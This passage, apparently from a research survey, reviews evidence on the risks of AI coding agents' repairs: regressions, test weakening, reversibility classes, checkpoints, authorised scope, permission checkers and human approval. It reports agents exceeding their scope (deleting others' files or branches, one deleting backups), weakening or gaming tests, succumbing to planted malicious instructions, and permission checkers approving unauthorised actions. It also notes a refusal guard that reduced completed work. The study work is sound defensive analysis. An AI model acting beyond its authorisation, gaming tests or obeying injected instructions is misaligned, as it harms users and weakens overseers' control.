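With the standard prompt, 26 of the 86 patches (30%) broke at least one test. With the map, 25 of 74 did, but the average number of broken tests per harmful patch fell from about 22 to about 6. The map therefore lowered repair risk by limiting the amount of damage, while the chance of some damage stayed roughly the same. Telling the model to write tests first made things worse when it did not know which existing tests to check.

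The 30% figure is probably far too high for today's leading models. Qwen3-Coder solved only 31% of the problems in this experiment, while the best model in Goel and colleagues' study solved 89.4% of those it tried on the same benchmark. A solution counts only if the previously passing tests still pass, so at most 10.6% of that model's attempts could have broken one of those tests.

A separate check can help an agent correct regressions before it finishes. *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) split the work on 445 editing tasks between a planner, an editor and a verifier that ran real tests. If a test failed, the editor got a description of the failure and could try again, up to three times. The system completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with 60% for a single agent, and the paper's automatic analysis of the system's failures found no regressions. However, the same kind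 of tests guided the repairs and determined the score, so the result does not rule out damage that those tests miss.

### How often agents weaken tests

An agent that can edit the tests could change them so that a bad repair passes. The evidence so far suggests that agents rarely do this openly in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) covers 504 work steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of these steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. No agent added a marker to skip a test, and no agent's code passed the agent's version of the tests while failing the original tests.

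A much larger comparison also gives some reassurance. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, analysed 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, of which 18,375 showed signs of agent involvement. They compared pull requests within the same project and allowed for differences in size. When an agent was involved, the odds that a pull request modified existing tests were 24% to 30% lower, and the odds that it deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower. Pull requests with agent involvement added new tests more often, and when they modified existing tests, they more often added assertions, the parts of a test that compare a result with the expected one.

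This does not settle how often agents weaken tests. An agent can make a test useless by changing just one expected value, and Milanese and colleagues did not judge whether each change made a test stronger or weaker. They also looked only at merged pull requests, so they would have missed cases where a reviewer noticed a weakened test and rejected the work.

### Why passing tests do not make a repair safe

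Repair risk matters even if the agent must pass the tests before anyone accepts its work, though some developers would disagree. A good test suite catches many bad repairs, and agents can run it after every change, but it checks only the cases that somebody thought to include. The garden shop's single-item invoice tests, for example, give the same result before and after the rounding fault is repaired.

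Existing tests often don't run the code that agents add. Milanese and colleagues cite research by Dipongkor and colleagues on 4,882 pull requests by agents, in which existing tests ran only 61.5% of the added lines in Java and 27% of those in Python. Even when a test runs a line, it may not check the result.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers judge repairs. In one audit, 877 AI-made patches had passed a benchmark's scoring tests, but 68 of them (about 8%) turned out to be wrong when the auditors ran all the project developers' tests. The auditors also compared the patches with the developers' own fixes on newly generated inputs, and 260 behaved differently. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference in behaviour is therefore a reason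 to check a patch more closely, but it doesn't prove that the patch is wrong.

Tests are weaker evidence when the AI that wrote the code also wrote them, because it may misunderstand the request in the same way both times. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks with AI-generated tests. Among the patches that passed these tests, 22% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% of those by GPT-4o failed other tests that the models had not seen. After the models revised their work using the generated tests, more patches passed, but the share of passing patches that failed the unseen tests rose to 26% and 36%. Both models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

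More recent models have also written tests that check too little. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers replaced a program's email-handling function with a single line that always returned zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it covered a case where the correct answer was zero. Agents also rely heavily on mocks, which stand in for parts of the program or outside services. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), agents added mocks in 36% of the commits where they worked on tests, compared with 26% for other commits. Mocks make tests faster and easier to run, but a test with a mock payment service cannot show that the real one works.

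Agent-written tests are still useful. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small bugs into patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. But they caught only 31% of the bugs in code that the task did not need, so they gave the least protection where the agent had gone beyond its task.

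Organisations can strengthen the evidence by keeping the original tests where the agent cannot edit them and running further tests that it has never seen. However, the added tests can themselves be wrong. Wu and colleagues mention a project that strengthened the tests for 500 tasks and found that, in 53 of them, the new tests required details specific to one solution. A test generated from faulty code can also preserve the fault. If the garden shop's agent wrote a test from the current invoice code, the test would accept a total of €3.66 and reject the correct €3.67.

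Even good tests reduce repair risk only by lowering the chance that a repair is wrong, not the loss if it is. Suppose 5% of the repairs that pass the garden shop's tests still contain a fault. If a fault in the address form costs €20 to fix, the repair risk is €1. If a faulty migration could destroy customer records worth €50,000, the repair risk is €2,500.

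## Which repairs can be undone

Being able to undo a repair reduces the loss if the repair goes wrong. Repairing the faulty migration carries a 5% chance of a €50,000 loss. Suppose the garden shop first makes a backup that a developer can restore for €400. If restoring always works, the repair risk falls from €2,500 to €20. If restoring fails one time in ten, the risk is about €268, of which €250 comes from failed restores.

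An action's reversibility covers whether someone can restore the earlier state, who can do so and what effects remain afterwards. It depends partly on the circumstances; a deletion, for example, can be reversed only if a saved copy exists. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios on when agents should ask before acting, includes the case of a user who wants an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, but the same request does not by itself justify deleting the image permanently.

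Whether even a simple action like closing a browser tab can be undone can depend on the circumstances. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found that unsaved text in a plain text box came back when they reopened the tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three. The test set-ups differed, so the browser itself may not be the cause, but a single reversibility label for "close tab" would be wrong some of the time.

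### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the access to write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

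Even with a detailed change log, an agent may be unable to undo a repair fully. It may lack permission to restore the old values, or an outsider may already have read the new ones.

They then sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Previewing a file edit | Act alone |
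| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which can leave a small trace after removal | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | Ask each time |
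| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without approval |

If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. A tool's class can also depend on how the agent uses it. A file editor, for example, is R0 in preview mode but higher when it saves. Lowering a class requires positive evidence, because even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, could call a function that changes data.

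A call nobody has classified counts as R4, unless the tool's maker has labelled it and the organisation trusts those labels. An agent would therefore have to ask a human before using a new tool, even harmlessly, until someone classified those uses. The opposite default would let the agent do permanent damage with a tool nobody had examined.

### How well the classes work

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to assign draft classes to 536 real tools. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

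Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. He agreed with the draft on 58 of 68 tools in R0 and R4, the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. Of the 31 tools drafted as R1, he left one there and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. An organisation that let agents act alone on everything in R1 would be relying on the class where the review supported the draft ratings least. The review measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement, because the reviewer was a coauthor who saw the AI's suggestions.

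The two researchers also applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

| When the rule asks for approval | Questions in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions it would have stopped to ask about, out of 29 |
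|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before every action that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| According to the reversibility classes and what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes did not reduce the number of questions compared with asking before every write. They covered more attacks only because they treated a web request as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers counted web requests as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18. No agent stopped during this replay, so the replay cannot show how much harm the rule would prevent.

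### When undoing an action erases someone else's work

A saved copy can itself cause damage if someone has changed the file since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit followed by a colleague's, then tried three ways of undoing the agent's part:

| Later change by a colleague | Put the saved copy back | Put it back only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Merge the versions |
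|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a human | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a human | Leaves the file for a human |

Similar problems arose in Git, a program that records a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. The usual command for undoing the latest commit worked until a colleague added a commit after the agent's. The command then removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. If the agent had committed during a merge, undoing the commit restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress.

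In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also erased the colleague's row. A check that only compared the database before the agent acted with the database after the deletion would have counted this as a success. Undoing a changed value was safer when the command applied only if the value was still the one the agent had written, because any later change was then left in place.

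Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they chose these cases deliberately and used small artificial files, so the tests do not show how often recovery works in practice. The tests applied edits one after another and did not cover simultaneous changes. They also acknowledge that R3 includes every change to access or availability, even one that is easy to reverse, and that the classes need clearer rules for separating sending information on purpose, which is always R4, from making a change that happens to trigger a notification.

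### Twelve action classes for finance

A simpler approach gives each kind of action a fixed label for how reversible it is. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action for banks and insurers, ranging from reading data to creating other agents. It labels drafting code "fully reversible", opening a pull request "reversible", merging it "semi-reversible", contacting a customer "hard to reverse" and moving money "irreversible". Its sample profile for a coding agent allows the agent to read, analyse, draft, and open pull requests, but not to merge, deploy, access secrets or change permissions.

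Fixed labels are easy to connect to an organisation's existing access controls, and nobody has to assess the context before each action. But they can make an action seem harder or easier to undo than it is. Deploying to production counts as "irreversible and risk-amplifying", although a shop that keeps the previous version can often reinstall it within minutes. Merging counts as semi-reversible, but a merge in the garden shop leads to a deployment that runs migrations on the live database.

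The last two classes also mix reversibility with consequences. "Amplifying", the label for creating another agent, describes how much further harm an action makes possible, not whether anyone can undo the action. Hsu and colleagues present the scheme as a draft for comment, and their open questions include how consistently different reviewers would apply it.

### Restoring and compensating

Restoring brings back the earlier state, while compensating makes the result acceptable through a further action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives two examples of compensating, which are sending a correction after a mistaken email and paying a fee to cancel a ticket. The idea comes from databases, where a long transaction called a saga is made up of steps, each paired with another step that can compensate for it. Once an agent has acted, better planning cannot remove the burden of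 compensating, but tools can reduce it, for instance by offering a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be undone. Zhai and colleagues classify it as compensable because the sender can correct it. Hsu and colleagues consider an external message hard to reverse, and Waghmare and Sufi consider it irreversible because the recipient may have read it. An organisation has to decide whether "undone" means that the recipient now has the right information or that they never saw the wrong information. A correction is usually enough if the email gave a wrong delivery date, but not if it contained someone else's medical file.

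Compensation is hard to automate because many effects are in systems the agent does not control. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked at 38 coding agents and agent platforms and found none that compensates for effects on outside systems. Several research prototypes do, but there were no public reports of anyone using them in real work.

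The agent also has to know which of its actions took effect. Suppose it asks a payment service to refund a customer and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the refund went through, trying again pays the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such lost replies for small open models. When the agents simply retried, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect. The same retries caused no duplicates on three services that could recognise a repeated request by its identifier.

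Agents also mishandle failures in their own code. A block of code may make two changes and crash before the third, and the agent then rewrites the block and runs it again. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied such recoveries in simulated apps, mainly a shopping app, and estimated that about 25% did harm, with an interval of 16% to 34%. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, such as placing an order. Others bought the wrong product or emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. In all 30 harmful cases in the main sample, the damage remained at the end.

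Most of those cases involved older or small models, so the rate for today's leading agents could be much lower. The problem with identifiers may last longer. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model had to attach an identifier to each operation, but it often invented a new one when it repeated the operation, so the identifier could not be used to detect the repeat. Identifiers are safer when the program around the model assigns them, but even then they cannot stop an agent from making a new mistake during recovery.

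### Why reversible does not mean harmless

A reversible error can be severe. If the garden shop's checkout stayed down for a day, the developer could restore the code exactly by reinstalling the previous version, but the shop would not recover the lost orders.

An irreversible error can do little harm. Suppose an agent prints the password to an empty test database in a public log. Nobody can make readers forget the password, so the disclosure is irreversible (R4). But if the developer changes the password before anyone uses it, the only harm is the few minutes spent replacing it.

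A rule based only on reversibility would block useful work, because customers often want things that can't be reversed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard that refuses any action that can't be adequately undone, and tests it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Scores for the two strongest models fell in five of six combinations. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the guard may have stopped damage they don't reflect.

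Agents become more careful when an action is permanent. Pochampally tested ten models, and making an action irreversible reduced how often they went ahead with it by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because many of the scenario pairs on reversibility and stakes also differed in some other way. Every model also asked less often when it carried out a task itself than when it judged a proposed action, so backups are still needed even when an agent seems cautious.

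### Checkpoints, dry runs and saved copies

A checkpoint is a saved state of a project that the user can return to. Claude Code creates one before each user request and deletes a session's saved files after about 30 days by default. Returning to a checkpoint reverses edits the agent made with its file-editing tools. It does not reverse changes made by commands the agent ran, most edits by its helper agents, or most changes people made outside the session. According to the documentation, users should keep using version control as well.

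Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a similar feature. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the feature restores only what belongs to the session, and the developer has to deal with any outside systems. After a rewind, the cancelled requests stay in the log, but the model no longer takes them into account, so an agent that has lost track of a payment might make it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which returning to a checkpoint led to double payments. A separate record of what the agent has already done in outside systems can prevent such repeats, but someone still has to check the record against those systems.

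Hapuarachchi collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features, including checkpoints, retries, approvals and logs. The run recovered fully in only 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome of the other 10 was unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rolling back in 1 of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. Most of the evidence came from bug reports, which people file when something breaks, so these figures are not failure rates. Logs had the best results, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and at least partial recovery in every report with a clear outcome, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

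A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. It helps prevent damage but can't undo it, and the result may be out of date by the time the agent acts. It can also miss anything missing from the test data, such as the delivery notes in the garden shop's trial of its migration. The shop would have found the problem if it had run the trial on a protected copy of the live database and counted the entries in each column the script would remove.

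Saving the state just before acting gives better protection if the copy is complete and someone has tested it. Waghmare and Sufi allow a saved copy to move an action into R1 only if the organisation has specified what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The agent must also confirm that the copy exists before it acts. The copy should be stored where the agent cannot delete it, since an agent has deleted one company's backups.

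A saved copy lets an agent undo an action, but it does not show that anyone wanted the action. In the replay of recorded runs, 15 additions to files qualified for R1 because the agent could have saved a copy of the file first. If the agent had made these additions without asking, users would have been spared one interruption in the ordinary runs. The other 14 additions came from runs with planted malicious instructions.

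### Undoing repairs in the garden shop

The garden shop keeps every version of its code, so its agent can reverse an edit in the repository. But once a repair is live, it also changes data and sends messages, and reversing the code does not undo those.

| Repair | Can the shop undo it? | What could remain or be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reformat the address form | Yes | Nothing |
| Delete the unused import | Yes | Wrong dates on invoices, if the import mattered |
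| Correct the rounding | Yes | Invoices sent in the meantime |
| Reissue the overnight invoices | No, only correct them again | Customers have two or more versions |
| Copy the delivery notes back from the backup | Yes, with a record of each change | Little, if the agent leaves newer notes alone |
| Restore the whole database | Only with a fresh copy of the current one | Orders placed since that copy |
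| Delete the logging line | Yes | Nothing, unless someone needed the log entries |
| Have the outside company delete its log entries | Probably not | The record of whose data it received |

For the rounding fault, the agent could correct the code and prepare new invoices without sending them, and the shop could undo both steps. Sending the invoices is harder to undo than changing the code, even though each invoice may correct only a cent.

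The delivery notes show how much the method of repair matters. If the shop restored the whole database, it would lose the overnight orders, but the payment company would still have the customers' money. Saving the current database first would let the shop reverse the restoration, but someone would then have to move by hand any orders that had arrived since. A safer repair is to load the backup into a separate database and copy only the notes into a new column. The agent should leave alone any new notes that customers have typed by then, and record which entries it filled so that it can later remove only the ones nobody has changed.

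The logging line is easy to delete or restore, but the disclosure can't be undone. Customers can't easily change their home addresses the way the shop could replace a leaked password. Asking the company to delete the entries would limit further harm, but the deletion could destroy the only record of whose details the company received, which the shop may need to meet its legal duties. The agent could list the affected order numbers before anyone requests the deletion, so the shop can still identify those customers.

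## What the agent is authorised to change, and what human approval adds

The garden shop's agent could correct the rounding, put the delivery notes back and ask the outside company to delete its log entries, but the developer has only asked it to review the release. Whether it may make any of these repairs depends on its authorised scope, meaning what the user or organisation has permitted it to change.

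An action can be harmless and easy to undo but still out of scope. Suppose a colleague is working on discount codes in a branch, a separate line of changes that will join the main code later, and the agent reformats a file there because its indentation is untidy. The program behaves as before, and Git can reverse the edit in seconds. But nobody gave the agent permission to touch the colleague's work, and the colleague may now have to untangle the reformatting from their own unfinished changes. An authorised action can also be irreversible and risky. If the shop's owner tells the agent to permanently delete every account unused for ten years, the agent has permission, but deleting the wrong accounts could do serious harm.

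Scope also differs from access, which is what the agent's sandbox and credentials let it do. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permissions and found that it had created extra files and changed the project's introductory page. No access control failed in either case, because the access was wider than the request. Narrower access would have helped, but it cannot prevent every change outside the request. An agent that has to delete old branches needs permission to delete branches, and that permission usually covers branches it should keep.

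### How agents come to exceed their scope

People tend to tell an agent what they want done without saying what it must not touch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

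Agents often guess in such cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on operations tasks with vague instructions. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Hints that an action would affect many things barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in about one in five harmless tasks. Both benchmarks are designed to find situations where agents overstep, so neither figure shows how often they do so in ordinary work.

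Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. It took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of tasks without the statement and 0.0% with it. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was reacting to the statement's wording rather than working out the limits from the task itself.

### What three permission checkers let through

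A permission checker is supposed to catch such actions before they happen. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent worked on 128 operations tasks, which involved cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting branches and old files. Every task had an answer key that defined which objects the agent could change, and an action that targeted anything else counted as out of scope.

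| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (out-of-scope actions approved) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| False-block rate (authorised actions blocked) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones. Claude Code's checker did the reverse. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that any of the checkers could distinguish the two kinds of action on these tasks. The figures also can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged different actions, proposed by its own agent.

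The wording of the request strongly affected what the agents proposed. At most 3% of requests led to an out-of-scope proposal when the user named the target. The share rose to 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code, and 75% for Codex, when the user gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my".

Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the recorded actions. The first was a stronger checker model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. In a separate set of banking and messaging tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions with the stronger model, up from 23.

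The second remedy, adding more context, did not lower the overall miss rate. The researchers used the same procedure with nine models, adding first the agent's tool outputs and then details such as each object's owner and status. The miss rate was 58% without this information, 62% with the tool outputs and 59% with both. Some models improved and others got worse. The false-block rate fell from 25% to 16%.

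### The rule nobody had written down

Both remedies failed because they left out the most important information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Looking up the owner would not have been enough, because ownership matters only if the user has limited the task to their own files.

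The researchers next added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and, in most cases, piece of software. For example, one statement limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and a component called auth. It did not list the files. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

| | Miss rate before | Miss rate with scope statement | False-block rate before | False-block rate with scope statement |
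|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the earlier ones because a checker does not always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The improvement is far larger than this variation, and both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter checker would normally reduce misses by blocking more authorised work.

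Context became useful once the checker had the scope statement. In the common procedure, the scope statement alone cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding the tool outputs brought it down to 2%, and adding the objects' details to 1%. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job number, so a checker that knows the rule "only alex's jobs" still needs the earlier output that shows whose job it is.

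The scope statements also changed what the agents tried to do. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

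The checkers had never seen the rules they were expected to apply, so the original miss rates arguably understate the checkers' ability. A person with the same information might have approved the same actions. The result still matters, because an organisation can't fix this problem just by buying a better model. The more important weakness is that the researchers took the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken statements, and the benchmark deliberately used ambiguous requests, so the improvement in ordinary use could be much smaller.

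### When low risk takes the place of permission

Some of the remaining errors came from mixing up authorisation with severity and reversibility. Codex's checker rates how well the request authorises an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

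The checker had therefore classified the action as probably unauthorised, then approved it because it would do little damage. The same reasoning would let the garden shop's agent reformat the colleague's branch. An organisation may decide to allow small changes of this kind, but it should write that into the scope so that the checker isn't left to decide how much unauthorised change is acceptable.

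### A scope statement for the garden shop

The garden shop could tell its agent, "You may edit and test code you added for this release, on your own branch. You may not merge it, change live data, or send anything to customers or other companies."

Under this rule, the agent may work on its own branch to reformat the address form, delete the import, correct the rounding and remove the logging line. It needs permission to deploy any of these changes, refill the delivery notes, reissue invoices or contact the log company. The rule treats the logging line the same as the indentation, although customers' addresses keep leaking until someone merges the correction. The shop could therefore authorise the agent in advance to deploy any change that only removes its own logging lines.

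The statement also has gaps. Suppose the agent added the date library to the project's list of outside software, and the colleague's discount branch now depends on it. If the agent removed the library, it would be undoing its own work, but it would also break the colleague's branch. Whoever wrote the statement probably did not think of this case, so the agent should ask.

### The same operation with a different permission

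Permission can also change while everything else stays the same. For example, a support agent may refund a customer until a manager withdraws its authority to do so. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains fifty scenarios built on this idea. Each scenario places one operation, with the same amounts and recipients, in four situations. The evidence permits the operation in two and forbids it in the other two, so a checker that always approves or always blocks gets half the situations wrong.

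Two of the eight checkers made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. One used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and the other used GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies. Another checker, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. A checker designed to detect harmful content allowed 72, which makes sense because an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive or dangerous.

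The perfect scores fit the explanation for the misses in the operations tasks, because here the checkers received the policy and the evidence in writing, and a fairly modest model could apply them. Policies with indirect permissions were harder. On 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B was still right 99.1% of the time, but Safeguard's accuracy fell to 84.2%. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of 767 permitted requests, including an employee's request to see an expense claim she had submitted.

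Jing and colleagues also found that a system can block forbidden actions without its checker recognising them. In one test, a smaller model had to explain its decision in a set format. It let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 of those cases its answer was unreadable and the system blocked the operation by default. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. Forcing the model to produce valid output raised this to 71, and still no forbidden operations got through. The two versions would score equally on prevented harm alone. Adding a second checker can also block many permitted operations. When Safeguard reviewed everything that Qwen3.5-27B had approved in the access-control examples, it caught one wrong approval and vetoed 171 correct ones.

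### What a 93% acceptance rate means

Asking a human can supply information the checkers lacked, but only if the human reads the question. The user who wanted the experiment files deleted knew whose files they meant, and would probably have stated the missing rule if the agent had asked them first, noting that some of the files belonged to a colleague.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It offers a permission checker as an alternative to these prompts, partly because of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People often cite the figure as proof that human approval is just a formality.

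We can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether a reviewer catches unacceptable requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are unacceptable. A perfect reviewer rejects those 70 and accepts the other 93%. A reviewer who rejects 7% of requests at random also accepts 93%, but stops only about five of the 70. To distinguish the two reviewers, we need to know how many unacceptable requests each approved.

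In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the excessive ones, so they distinguished between the two to some extent but still approved many excessive actions. Their approval rates also varied widely by action: 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

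Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone who sees a proposal to call the airport may decide it is a good idea, and approving it brings it into scope. The experiment also took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk, so it is weak evidence of how people behave when they answer such prompts all day.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, which should have reduced fatigue. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan added more people to the rule-setting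 group after the initial random assignment, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

### How developers approve agents' actions

Studies of developers rely mostly on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share who did so for a given type was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%).

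Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, only slightly below the 67% among other developers. A code review can't catch everything an action does, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. But developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without close review.

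Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their respondents how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most (77%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Several interviewees were less attentive when the agent was working in a sandbox. That can be sensible, since attention is limited and a mistake in a sandbox usually does little harm.

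Approval prompts don't always give users enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script, which even a careful reader can't see from the prompt.

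### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent asks too little when it goes ahead with something consequential that the user would have wanted to decide. It asks too much when it interrupts the user about something they have already settled or don't care about. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for both in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. Among the 6,623 failures they found, 276 (4.2%) involved asking too little and 81 (1.2%) involved asking too much. Another 498 (7.5%) involved work outside the scope of the task.

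People rarely write a post about one unnecessary question, so these figures do not mean that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users, and the failures these users had met most often were not the ones Reddit users reported most often. The experienced users rated the severity of needless questions at 1.9 out of 5 on average, among the lowest of the 23 kinds of failure. They considered asking too little more serious and hard to notice.

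This suggests that an agent should ask when in doubt, but the ratings cover one question at a time. A single needless question takes the user a few seconds. A hundred of them can teach the user to click "allow" without reading, even when the question is important. Part of the harm from asking too often is therefore easy to miss, because it occurs in cases where the agent was right to ask but the user paid no attention.

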